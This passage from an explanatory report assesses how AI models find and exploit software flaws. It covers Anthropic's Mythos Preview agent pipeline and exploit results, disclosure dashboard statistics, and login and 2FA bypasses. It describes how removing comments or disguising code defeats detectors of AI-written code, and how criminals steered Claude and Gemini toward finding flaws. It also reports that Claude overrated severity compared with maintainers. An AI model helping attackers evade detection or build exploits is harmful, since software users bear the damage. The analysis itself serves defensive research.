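None of these studies was designed to test exploit scripts, which differ from both puzzle solutions and ordinary software. A detector could easily mistake an unusual human-written exploit for AI code. Google's analysts may do better because they read attackers' code for a living, but Google has not published how often they are right.

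*From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tests a more cautious detector on code from recent models. The researchers trained one copy of a small code model on AI-written files and another on human-written files. The detector checks which copy gives each piece of a new file the higher probability. To make AI files that matched the human ones, the researchers had one model summarise a human file and another, such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, write a new file from the summary alone.

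The researchers set the detector to flag only 1% of the human files, and at that setting the basic version caught 47% of the files that were wholly or partly AI-written. Files from four models absent from its training data were no harder to catch. The detector also wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of 19,445 files from before 2022, when little AI-written code existed, and only 0.33% of the Python files among them. These results are encouraging for Google's method because a strict enough standard can keep false accusations rare. But the strict setting missed more than half of the AI files, and the researchers call their results an upper bound rather than an estimate of real-world performance.

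With Xu and colleagues' figures and those of Chauhan and Nur, the earlier calculation can use measured ratios instead of invented ones:

| Detector and test | AI code caught | Human code flagged | Times likelier if AI wrote it | 10% becomes | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, own test | 47% | 1% | 47 | 84% | 98% |
| Xu and colleagues, comments removed | 21% | 1% | 21 | 70% | 96% |
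| Xu and colleagues, outside collection | 14.5% | 1% | 14.5 | 62% | 94% |
| Chauhan and Nur, competition test | 94% | 24% | 3.9 | 30% | 80% |

The illustrative figure of 20 is therefore within the range researchers have measured, although they measured it on ordinary code. The outside collection in the third row is code that other researchers gathered by different methods. After Xu and colleagues retrained the detector on examples from that collection, it caught 94%. Much of what a detector learns thus applies only to the collection it was trained on, and no public collection of AI-written criminal exploits exists for training one.

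### Edited code and changing habits

The row for code without comments matters most for the May case, because tutorial-style comments were one of Google's main traces. Removing comments more than halved the share of AI files that Xu and colleagues' detector caught, and an attacker can delete comments in seconds. Spacing and layout were weak clues. A test that used only spacing scored 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5, and erasing all formatting barely affected the main detector. If Google's "textbook" format means mainly neat layout, it adds little evidence beyond the comments.

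AI-written code is even harder to detect when it is mixed with human-written code. At the strict setting, the detector caught only 11% of files in which a model had written less than a fifth of the lines. This method will usually miss an exploit if a criminal writes most of it and asks a chatbot to fix one function.

According to *Droid* (2025), which introduced a large collection of AI-written code, detectors trained in the ordinary way are also vulnerable to AI code that someone has altered to look human. Training on disguised examples helps. The best detector that Orel and colleagues tested was trained this way, and it mistook only 7% of the disguised AI code in its test for human-written code.

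A tidy style is weaker evidence of AI authorship in 2026 than it once was. *code_transformed* (2025) reports that code on GitHub has been moving towards qualities typical of AI-written solutions, such as being easier to maintain. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) found that projects with signs of AI use used longer names, and that newer projects resembled one another more in their naming than older ones did. Some of this change may come from people copying AI style and some from AI writing the code.

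Style is also a poor guide to which model wrote the code. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports nearly 90% accuracy in identifying which of 20 models wrote a JavaScript program. But that test supplied the full list of candidate models, which investigators seldom have. When Orel and colleagues tested how well detectors identify a model's family, the average score was 0.15 for models in the detectors' training data and 0.05 for new ones. It is therefore unsurprising that Google did not name the model the criminals used.

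### Only careless scripts give themselves away

Careful criminals can remove the traces of AI authorship from their code, so the cases that analysts identify by style will make criminals who use AI look clumsier than they are.

A clean script is also weak evidence of human authorship. In the earlier illustration, 60% of AI-written scripts and 98% of human-written ones had no traces. An analyst who starts with a 50% estimate of AI authorship and finds a clean script should lower it only to about 38%.

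Selection can also produce false alarms. An investigator who checks 1,000 human-written scripts with a method that wrongly flags 1% of them will get about ten apparent AI cases. If the investigator publishes only the most striking one, readers cannot judge how surprising it is without knowing how many scripts were checked. Google has not given that number for the May case, but an invented CVSS score is much rarer than neat formatting, so it is less likely to appear by chance.

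Hurst expects style to become less useful as evidence because features that used to give AI away now serve as camouflage, so checks that look for them will miss cases. His examples are CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families in Google's report whose developers padded them with harmless AI-generated code to hide the malicious part. LONGSTREAM, for instance, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. These examples support only part of his argument, because the padding makes malware look more innocent but can make the use of AI more obvious. Google's analysts inferred AI's role in CANFAIL partly from comments that described blocks of code as unused. Criminals who remove such comments threaten the method more directly.

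### What would be stronger evidence

Records from the company that runs the model would be far stronger evidence of AI authorship than the code's style. They could show what the criminals asked, when, and whether they already knew about the flaw. Google can describe how another group, UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a security expert and search router software for flaws, because the group used Google's own model. In the May case, any such records would have to come from another company, and no provider would have them if the criminals ran a downloadable model on their own computers.

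Chats on a seized computer could be just as informative, and they would survive even if the model ran locally. If the first message described the hardcoded exception and asked for a script, a person had probably found the flaw, but if the criminals uploaded the program and the model pointed out the exception, AI had found it. Investigators sometimes recover the tools too. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Google had found an exposed server holding an AI system that built exploits. Such a system is much more direct evidence of AI authorship than the style of a finished script.

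A confession would help show whether AI wrote the code if it included details that investigators could check. Without them, it would be weak evidence, because a criminal might exaggerate AI's role to attract buyers or downplay it to seem more skilled.

Researchers could also give models the unpatched code, without hinting where to look, and count how often the models report the exception. The models would have to predate the patch, because later ones might have learned the answer in training. If the models found the flaw in most attempts, the criminals could have found it the same way with little effort, though this would not prove that they did. If capable models kept missing it, discovery by AI would look less likely. This is the only one of these tests that outsiders could run without help from the police or an AI company, but they would need to know which tool Google was describing.

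## How AI systems find and exploit unknown flaws

Outsiders cannot run that test on the unnamed tool in the May case, but researchers have used AI models to search plenty of other software for flaws, and their results help in judging how plausible Google's account is. The most detailed description is Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 7 April 2026), which describes a month of searching for unknown flaws with the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview.

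### How an agent searches a program

The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment without internet access, and started an AI agent inside it. They told the agent little more than to find a security vulnerability. It then chose which code to read, which commands to run and which debugging tools to use.

A big program can have thousands of files, so the researchers first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that processes raw data from the internet or checks who a user is might get a 5. They then gave each agent a different file, starting with the highest-rated, because otherwise hundreds of agents might have found the same flaw.

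Each agent worked much as a human auditor would. It read the code and formed a hypothesis, such as that the program never checks the length of an incoming message. It tested the hypothesis by running the program, sometimes after adding code to show what was happening inside, and then refined or abandoned it. At the end, it reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with a proof of concept and instructions for reproducing it.

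Another agent then judged whether the flaw in each report was "real and interesting". It discarded reports of genuine flaws that would affect almost nobody. This agent ran on the same model as the first one, so it may have made some of the same mistakes. Anthropic also paid human experts to check the most serious reports before sending them out.

Mandiant splits the search into more steps, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026). One agent maps the program, and a person checks the map before the search continues. Other agents list every place where outside input enters, gather the permission checks that apply there, and propose flaws such as a missing authorisation check. Several agents, using a setting that makes their reasoning more varied, assess each proposal, and another agent sorts the proposals into confirmed,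 disproven and rejected. A consultant then tries to reproduce each confirmed flaw, and Mandiant discards any that the consultant can't reproduce.

Over ten months, this tool produced tens of thousands of findings but only 12 CVEs, with about a dozen more pending. The low CVE count doesn't mean that nearly all the findings were wrong, because flaws in a company's private code rarely receive CVEs. In one investigation of stolen source code, the tool found more than 100 verified high-severity flaws in two days.

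According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome browser team runs its critic agent in a separate context, which should keep it from inheriting the first agent's assumptions. The team also scans the same code several times, because a model may miss a flaw on one run and find it on the next.

### Why memory errors are easy to confirm

Language models can write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, so a search on this scale needs a quick way to reject false ones. For memory-safety flaws, programmers already had Address Sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program and stops it with an error message as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't. If an agent's proof of concept triggers one of these checks, the program has made a memory error, regardless of how a model judges the report. Anthropic had earlier used the same approach with Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available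 model, and sent the makers of Firefox 112 bugs, all of which were real.

This is one reason Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory-safety flaws. They also had the most experience with such flaws, and finding them is a hard test. Operating systems and browsers are written largely in languages that allow memory errors, and people have audited that code so often that few easy mistakes remain.

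Confirming that a bug exists does not show that it is dangerous. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old memory error in FFmpeg, a video library that most large video services use, that years of fuzzing had missed. An attacker can use the error to write a few bytes in the wrong place and crash the program, but the researchers thought it would be hard to do anything worse.

Logic flaws trigger no automatic warning, so identifying one requires working out what the program should have done. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could do this and had found several kinds of logic flaw, including ways to bypass logins, but they acknowledged that they could no longer confirm such findings with near-perfect accuracy.

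For some software, the automatic check therefore covers only a small share of the flaws. Maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program built into phones, cars and web servers, confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 up to November. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a memory-safe programming language would most likely have prevented only 14 of them.

### From flaw to exploit in Anthropic's tests

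Carlini and colleagues measured exploit-writing separately from discovery by starting with flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox 147 and that Firefox 148 had fixed. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, and in 29 more cases it gained control of a processor register, which is a step towards a working exploit.

The researchers did not publish the exact number of attempts, so nobody can convert the 181 successes into a rate. The task was also easier than a real attack, because the exploits ran against a test harness that imitates part of Firefox but leaves out the sandbox, which confines a hijacked web page to its own process. A real attacker would need another flaw to escape the sandbox. Both models faced the same simplified target, so the increase from 2 to 181 is still large.

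A second experiment tested both discovery and exploitation. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a continuous fuzzing service. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data. The researchers grade the worst crash from each run on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control over which code the program runs next.

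| Model | Steps 1 and 2 | Steps 3 and 4 | Step 5: full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | 150 to 175 at step 1, about 100 at step 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

The ten programs that Mythos Preview took over had all available patches, so flaws that were already known and fixed cannot explain the result. It succeeded in ten of 7,000 runs, or one in 700, but that low rate offers little protection against an attacker who can afford thousands of runs and needs only one to succeed.

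In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but that figure understates the cost of finding it, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

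The most complete published example is a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let anyone on the internet take full control of certain file servers without a password. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote a working exploit after several hours of scanning, without human help after the first request. The flaw is now public as CVE-2026-4747, so outsiders can check that it is real. An independent security company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw with human guidance, so the newer model's advantage here was that it did not need help. The task was also easier because the usual defences against this type of attack happened not to apply to that code.

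For several browsers, the model found the flaws and built the core of an exploit alone, but the researchers then worked with it to make the attack more serious. Carlini and colleagues also gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

The researchers regard results on old flaws as weaker evidence, because descriptions of those flaws may have been in the model's training data. In a few cases, Mythos Preview did refer to published guides to the flaw it was supposed to exploit. A previously unknown flaw cannot have been in the training data, so finding one is a better test.

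### Exploits the model could not build

Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, it had not managed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It succeeded only with local attacks, in which someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine gains full control. Even these usually required combining two to four flaws.

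Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps one cloud customer's programs apart from another's. The flaw lets a customer's program write into memory outside its own area, which could crash the host machine. Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw into a working exploit.

These failures show why a count of flaws shouldn't be treated as a count of exploits, but they are weaker evidence about the May case than they seem. To exploit a memory error, an attacker must arrange the contents of memory very precisely despite defences designed to prevent this. An attacker who knows that a login wrongly skips its second check only has to meet the condition that causes the skip. Opus 4.6 almost never exploited memory errors unaided, but a public model with the same weakness might still have been able to help the criminals Google described.

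### The disclosure dashboard

In April, Carlini and colleagues could describe only a few of their findings because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of them. In May, Anthropic began publishing running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) covers findings from 1 November 2025 to 2 November 2026.

| Step | Findings | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
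| Candidates | 37,966 | A model produced a crash or a hypothesis |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | An expert checked it |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | The expert reproduced it and considered it a real flaw |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Maintainers of the software received a report |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainers answered |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainers changed the code |

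Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis, counted before anyone has checked it. The candidate count, the largest number on the dashboard, is therefore the weakest evidence of real flaws.

Anthropic sent 3,225 reports, 63% of the total, to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. It warns that these reports may include false positives. Another 1,862 reports had been reviewed by one of the six outside firms. Some confirmed flaws have not yet been reported, and Anthropic attributes this backlog to limited capacity.

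Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2% is the share of reviewed findings that were valid (6,009 of 6,376). Outside firms reviewed only 17% of the 37,966 candidates, and these were not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritises findings that look critical or highly severe. Nobody knows whether the rate would be higher or lower for the rest, so it may not apply to all 37,966, which would imply about 35,800 real flaws.

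The label "valid" also covers real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because no attacker could normally reach the code. By May, outside reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% valid but only 62.4% high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme to give makers of important software early access to the model.

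By November, the firms and Claude gave the same severity rating in 88% of 1,868 cases, most of which both rated high. But the firms agreed with only 170 (56%) of Claude's 302 critical ratings, and they lowered most of the others to high.

A firm can judge a finding valid after reproducing a crash, without showing that an attacker could get anything useful from it. The Linux flaws that Mythos Preview could not exploit over a network would all count as valid by this standard. A patch is stronger evidence that a flaw matters, because a maintainer outside Anthropic chose to fix it, but maintainers also fix bugs that no attacker could use.

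On 22 May the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects, according to a post on a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November it showed more than three times as many flaws, in 680 projects, but maintainers had patched only 12% of them. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get to prepare a fix, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and others have too much work. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

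The November totals exclude many findings that Anthropic had reported but later discovered were duplicates of one another.

### What a published hash proves

Anthropic cannot publish details of unpatched flaws without helping attackers, but it wants credit for having found them. It therefore publishes a hash of each report, a short string of characters computed from the document with a standard formula. Nobody can feasibly work out the document from the hash, or write a different document that produces the same one. Once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can compute the hash again and check whether it matches. The April post contained 15 hashes, and the dashboard's ledger held 7,349 by 2 November.

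A hash proves that Anthropic had a particular document when it published the hash, but not that the document describes a real flaw. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the file could even be empty. If the published report matches the hash, nobody has changed it, but someone still has to run the proof of concept to see whether the flaw exists.

A hash is also no evidence of who found the flaw, since a human researcher's report can be hashed just as well as a model's. Someone who doubts that Claude found these flaws would need other evidence, such as logs of the agents' runs.

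The ledger lists a "date committed" for each hash. That date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared in public, so a sceptic can rely only on the date of the earliest copy that an outsider saved.

A company could also publish thousands of hashes and open only the ones that turned out well. Anthropic limits this by never deleting a hash from the ledger, so outsiders can see and count withdrawn entries.

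Anthropic doesn't publish a total for the hashes it has opened. The dashboard's lists of CVEs and GitHub security advisories include 98 distinct findings, 1.3% of the ledger. The total is probably higher, because maintainers can fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in late summer the security company VulnCheck found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, across 113 projects. Even 202 would be less than 3% of the hashes in November.

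In June, Garrity (2026) reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings were still secret after Anthropic's 90-day limit had passed. Anthropic's policy allows extensions and other exceptions, so the company may not have broken its own rules, but those exceptions make it hard to hold it to a date.

Garrity later doubted the true positive rate because the ledger contained more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). But Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to the report produces a new hash, so a withdrawn entry is not necessarily a false alarm. He also pointed out that Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws when the ledger showed 202. Part of that gap may be due to timing, since Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details.

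His comparison of severity ratings is harder to explain away. Of the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe.

He also found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. In one OpenSSL case, the startup AISLE had discovered the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. These flaws may have been unknown when Claude found them, but they were no longer zero-days when Anthropic told the maintainers. The overlap is also evidence that the flaws were real, because two parties found them separately.

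### Other companies' results

In 2024, Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, found a memory-safety flaw in the SQLite database. According to ITPro, the developers fixed the flaw the day it was reported to them, before it appeared in an official release. Google believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable flaw of this type in widely used software.

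In July 2025, Big Sleep found another flaw in SQLite. According to Google Cloud, only attackers knew about it, and they were about to use it. Techzine reported that Google's threat analysts had seen signs that someone was preparing an attack but could not work out which flaw was involved, and that Big Sleep identified it. As in the May case, Google's account of the attackers' plans relied on its own intelligence. But this time Google named the affected software, so outsiders could examine the fix.

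By 2026, Google was running Big Sleep and CodeMender, another of its AI tools, on Chrome every 24 hours and checking all proposed code changes. In May alone, these checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. Separate agents using Gemini found a flaw that had been in Chrome for 13 years. It would have let an attacker who had already taken over a web page's process read files on the user's computer.

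Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two consecutive Chrome versions, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. By late July, the total for 2026 was over 1,800, according to SecurityWeek (2026). Google did not report how many of these its own agents had found. Outside researchers had sent Chrome more bug reports by March than in all of 2025, so their reports account for some of the rise. Google still uses fuzzing, which it finds especially good at catching bugs that arise when distant parts of the program interact.

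Companies in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview on their own code. Anthropic reported that after a month, it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged the model's false-alarm rate to be better than that of human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

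Mozilla's number is the most convincing of these, because Mozilla had to change its own browser 271 times. But the partners had extra budget, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits at the launch, according to the programme's main page, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Other companies' models also find real flaws. Before Mythos Preview was used on curl, curl's developers had used tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI (Codex Security). Stenberg (2026) estimated in *curl up 2026 summary* that these tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, and probably a dozen or more CVEs, in eight to ten months.

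### What curl's maintainers accepted and rejected

Curl is a demanding test for an AI system because its developers have fuzzed and audited it for years. They also publish their verdicts on the reports they receive. In May 2026, someone with access to the AI model Mythos Preview used it to scan about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent the report to Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. It judged three to be false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour, and the fifth to be an ordinary bug.

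A larger test followed in November, when curl joined OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects. The first report listed 45 vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic rated one medium severity and 44 low. Stenberg and his colleagues accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. For the remaining one, the suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

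These results are consistent with the dashboard's high rate of valid findings. In 41 of the 45 cases (91%), the scanner had found a real problem in curl. But it had labelled all 45 as vulnerabilities, and only 11% qualified. Curl's maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered that percentage. Even so, they classed 80% of these reports as ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the reports they had received earlier in the year.

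The May scan probably also missed many flaws. By the end of that month, curl was on course to reach 30 published CVEs for 2026 by midyear, and by November its maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl's developers were shortening their release schedule to fix 22 at once. One was rated high, the first in curl since 2023. He did not reveal who or what had found them, and some may be in code written after May, but many were likely there when Mythos Preview scanned the program. A single scan that finds one flaw is therefore poor evidence that a program has few others.

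Each accepted flaw also takes human time. In May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his working days on them. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July to recover.

### How much better was Mythos Preview?

After his first look at the results, Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos Preview "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it found flaws at a more advanced level than earlier AI tools had. But he wrote in the same post that AI tools are far better than older, conventional ones at finding security flaws.

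Security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), rejecting the idea that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also found it suspicious that maintainers had patched almost none of the reported flaws, and criticised Anthropic for asking the public to trust it without publishing the details. His post doesn't compare models, so his claim about their relative ability is only asserted. His complaint about secrecy was fair in June but has weakened since, as Anthropic has made more reports public.

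The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the sceptics were partly right. It separated finding flaws from exploiting them. In writing exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend across some fifteen benchmarks. Some people had missed this because the first outside tests used an early version of the model and several of the tests were too easy to show differences between the best models.

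Epoch AI could not tell how much AI systems had improved at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had just begun to spend much more on searching, and an older model with the same budget might have produced a similar rise. AISLE reported that even small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This weakens Anthropic's case less if the models were given only short extracts of code, because recognising a flaw in an extract is easier than finding it in a whole program.

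Epoch AI thought that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves experts' time. Later evidence supports the claim about severity less well, given the verdicts on curl and the firms' disagreement with almost half of Claude's critical ratings.

Newer models have surpassed Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, and in October it opened its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, to qualifying security professionals under an expanded access program.

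The sceptics' argument removes one objection to Google's account of the May case. Google thought the criminals had most likely not used Mythos. If only Mythos Preview could find subtle flaws, that would count against the claim that AI found this one. But if Stenberg and Schneier are right that other models were about as good at finding flaws, the criminals could have used a publicly available model.

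## AI and flaws in login software

Most of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, but the May flaw was a mistake in a login's rules. When such a mistake lets the wrong person in, the server looks up an account, compares some values and opens a session, just as it does for the right person. Someone has to state who should get in, and after which checks, before the result can be called a flaw.

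### Stating the rule

To confirm a logic flaw, a tester has to show that the software behaves as reported and that its makers did not intend this. Everyone knows that a wrong password should fail, so a tester who logs in with one has proved the flaw. Password bypasses are therefore among the easiest logic flaws to confirm.

A skipped second factor is harder to classify as a flaw, because many services skip it on purpose. A service may remember a trusted laptop for a month, or leave the check to another company when the user signs in with an outside account. Vikunja, a task-management program, did not ask users who had switched on 2FA for a one-time code when they signed in with an outside account. Some services would consider that normal, since the outside company may run its own check. Vikunja's developers treated it as a 2FA bypass and changed the program to refuse such logins, according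 to Corgea's *Vikunja has TOTP Two-Factor Authentication Bypass via OIDC Login Path*.

A model can look for the intended rule in the code. Function names, comments, error messages, tests and inconsistencies all contain hints about what the developer wanted. If nine pages of a website check that the visitor is an administrator and the tenth does not, the omission is probably a mistake. Google Threat Intelligence Group was referring to this kind of reasoning when it described leading models as "effectively reading the developer's intent". Carlini and colleagues reported the same ability in Mythos Preview but gave no success rate for logic flaws.

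A model can also infer the wrong rule, as Mythos Preview did when it reported three documented behaviours of curl as flaws.

Google also cautioned that leading models struggle with "complex enterprise authorization logic". Authorisation decides what a person may do once authentication has established who they are. In a large company, it may depend on job roles, departments and contracts, with the rules spread over many systems. Some rules may exist only in settings or be known only to staff, so a model reading the code of one program cannot find them. The caveat is consistent with Google's account of the May flaw, which it described as a contradiction within one program, but it is a reason not to assume that models would do as well on a bank's internal permissions.

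Some attackers have tried to make models better at this work. Google saw them experiment with a plug-in for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that contained lessons from more than 85,000 flaws reported to WooYun, a Chinese bug-reporting platform, between 2010 and 2016. Google's analysts thought the plug-in could steer a model towards logic flaws that it might otherwise not prioritise.

OpenAI's Codex Security, an AI agent that searches code for flaws, starts by writing down the missing rule. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, it drafts a threat model describing what the software does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed, which the software's owners can correct before the search. Where possible, the agent then tests suspected flaws on an isolated copy of the software. OpenAI reported that false positives fell by more than half while customers were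 trying the tool, but it did not publish the starting rate. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, which describes the same product under its earlier name, says it can also find logic flaws.

### Login flaws on Anthropic's dashboard

Anthropic's dashboard classes four of its 98 published CVE and advisory findings as authentication bypasses. None of the 98 titles mentions a second factor.

The most serious of the four is CVE-2026-29198 in Rocket.Chat, a workplace chat program. On servers that let people sign in with an outside account, the flaw let a stranger with no account act as an administrator, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GEM3N3N3 · rocketchat/rocket.chat*. An Anthropic researcher used Claude to find the flaw, checked it personally and reported it to the maintainers on 19 February 2026. They replied the same day, rated it critical and released a patch on 22 April. No outside security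 firm reviewed it. The report does not mention a second factor, but a server that treats an intruder as a logged-in administrator would not normally require one.

Unlike the flaw in May, this was an injection flaw, in which Rocket.Chat's server could treat part of a request as a database instruction. Google had specifically contrasted the May flaw with injection flaws, which conventional tools are designed to catch. CVE-2026-29198 shows that AI can find a way round a login, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can spot two rules that contradict each other.

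The ledger entry also shows why the dates attached to Anthropic's hashes are weak evidence. It dates the hash 19 February, but the hashed document gives its own creation date as 14 May. The hash could not have existed in February, so it does not show that Anthropic knew of the flaw before the patch. The email is better evidence, because Rocket.Chat could contradict Anthropic if the email's date were wrong.

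Anthropic classes another Rocket.Chat flaw, CVE-2026-48929, as an authentication bypass, but this one let people without an account delete other people's uploaded files, including those in private channels. Mythos Preview found it, and Ophion Security reported it to the maintainers. An outside firm and the maintainers both rated its severity high, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QXNF2N9K · rocketchat/rocket.chat*.

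The other two are a server authentication bypass in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, and a flaw in the user impersonation feature of Craft CMS, a website builder. Both have public advisories.

Anthropic has also published findings in Supabase Auth, an open-source login service that developers build into their own apps. Three concern the second factor:

- Someone who had stolen a login token issued before the second-factor check could obtain a session marked as having passed it, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-CT4ZXP4Z · supabase/auth*.
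- A session that had lost its second-factor status could regain it, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-96NHD13X · supabase/auth*. Claude rated this flaw low.
- Someone with a stolen token could add a passkey to the victim's account without a fresh second-factor check, although Supabase requires one before adding other second factors. Claude rated this flaw medium in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-0JJXMV3G · supabase/auth*.

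Anthropic credits Claude with finding all three flaws, and Mythos Preview with the low- and medium-rated ones. Neither Supabase nor an outside firm has rated those two. The passkey finding is a good example of inferring a rule from an inconsistency, but Supabase may have had a reason to treat passkeys differently. The dashboard lists no CVE or GitHub advisory for any of the three. Publication does not prove that Supabase fixed them, because Anthropic promised in April to release details within 135 days of reporting a flaw.

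These findings concern the second factor, but they are less useful to a criminal than the May flaw appears to have been. An attacker would need a token from the victim's session, and such tokens are harder to get in bulk than leaked passwords.

In May, Anthropic reported a fourth Supabase flaw, in the handling of codes that complete a sign-in. Supabase patched it on 13 July, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-CGR7Y3J8 · supabase/auth* (2026). The flaw did not involve a second factor.

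### What Anthropic claimed in April

Carlini and colleagues claimed more broadly in their April post on Mythos Preview that they had found "a large number" of logic flaws in web applications. Some let people without an account make themselves administrators, and others let them "log in without knowledge of their password or two-factor authentication code".

The researchers did not name the affected software or say how many login bypasses there were, and maintainers had not yet patched any of the web flaws that Anthropic had reported. The researchers published hashes for other unpatched flaws but not for these, so outsiders cannot tell which later disclosures, if any, the claims referred to.

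The wording also doesn't specify what caused the login bypasses. If a server lets a stranger in without checking anything, it skips the second factor along with the password, even if the code that checks the second factor is correct. In that case, the April bypasses would be more dangerous than the May one, which required a password, but they may not show that a model can find flaws in 2FA rules.

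The Rocket.Chat administrator flaw fits part of the April description. Anthropic reported it in February, and it was still unpatched on 7 April. But its ledger entry credits Claude and doesn't name Mythos Preview, though other entries do, so it may not be one of the flaws in the post. As of November, no title in the dashboard's CVE and advisory lists clearly matched the claim about logging in without a password or second factor.

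### GitHub's search agents

GitHub Security Lab, a research team at the code-hosting company GitHub, uses AI agents to look for flaws. Its page *All advisories discovered with AI agents* lists nearly 50 advisories from 2025 and 2026. Most concern access to data or the automated systems that build software. Two concern logins, and none describes a 2FA bypass.

Another flaw in Rocket.Chat, CVE-2026-28514, is the more serious. It let an attacker log in as any user who had a password by entering any password, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-28514* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database. The program treated the password check as a success without waiting for it to finish. The agent also found an injection flaw in the same service, CVE-2026-30833. With both flaws, an attacker did not need to know a full username.

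GitHub Security Lab credits its Taskflow Agent with the discovery and says two employees, Peter Stöckli and Man Yue Mo, verified it by hand. Rocket.Chat fixed the password flaw in seven versions of its software. The case is strong evidence that the flaw was real, and the behaviour was obviously wrong. It is weaker evidence that the agent understood the developer's intentions, because some conventional code checkers can also flag code that treats an unfinished check as a result.

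The other login flaw was in Outline, a program for sharing documents within a team, and it let suspended users connect.

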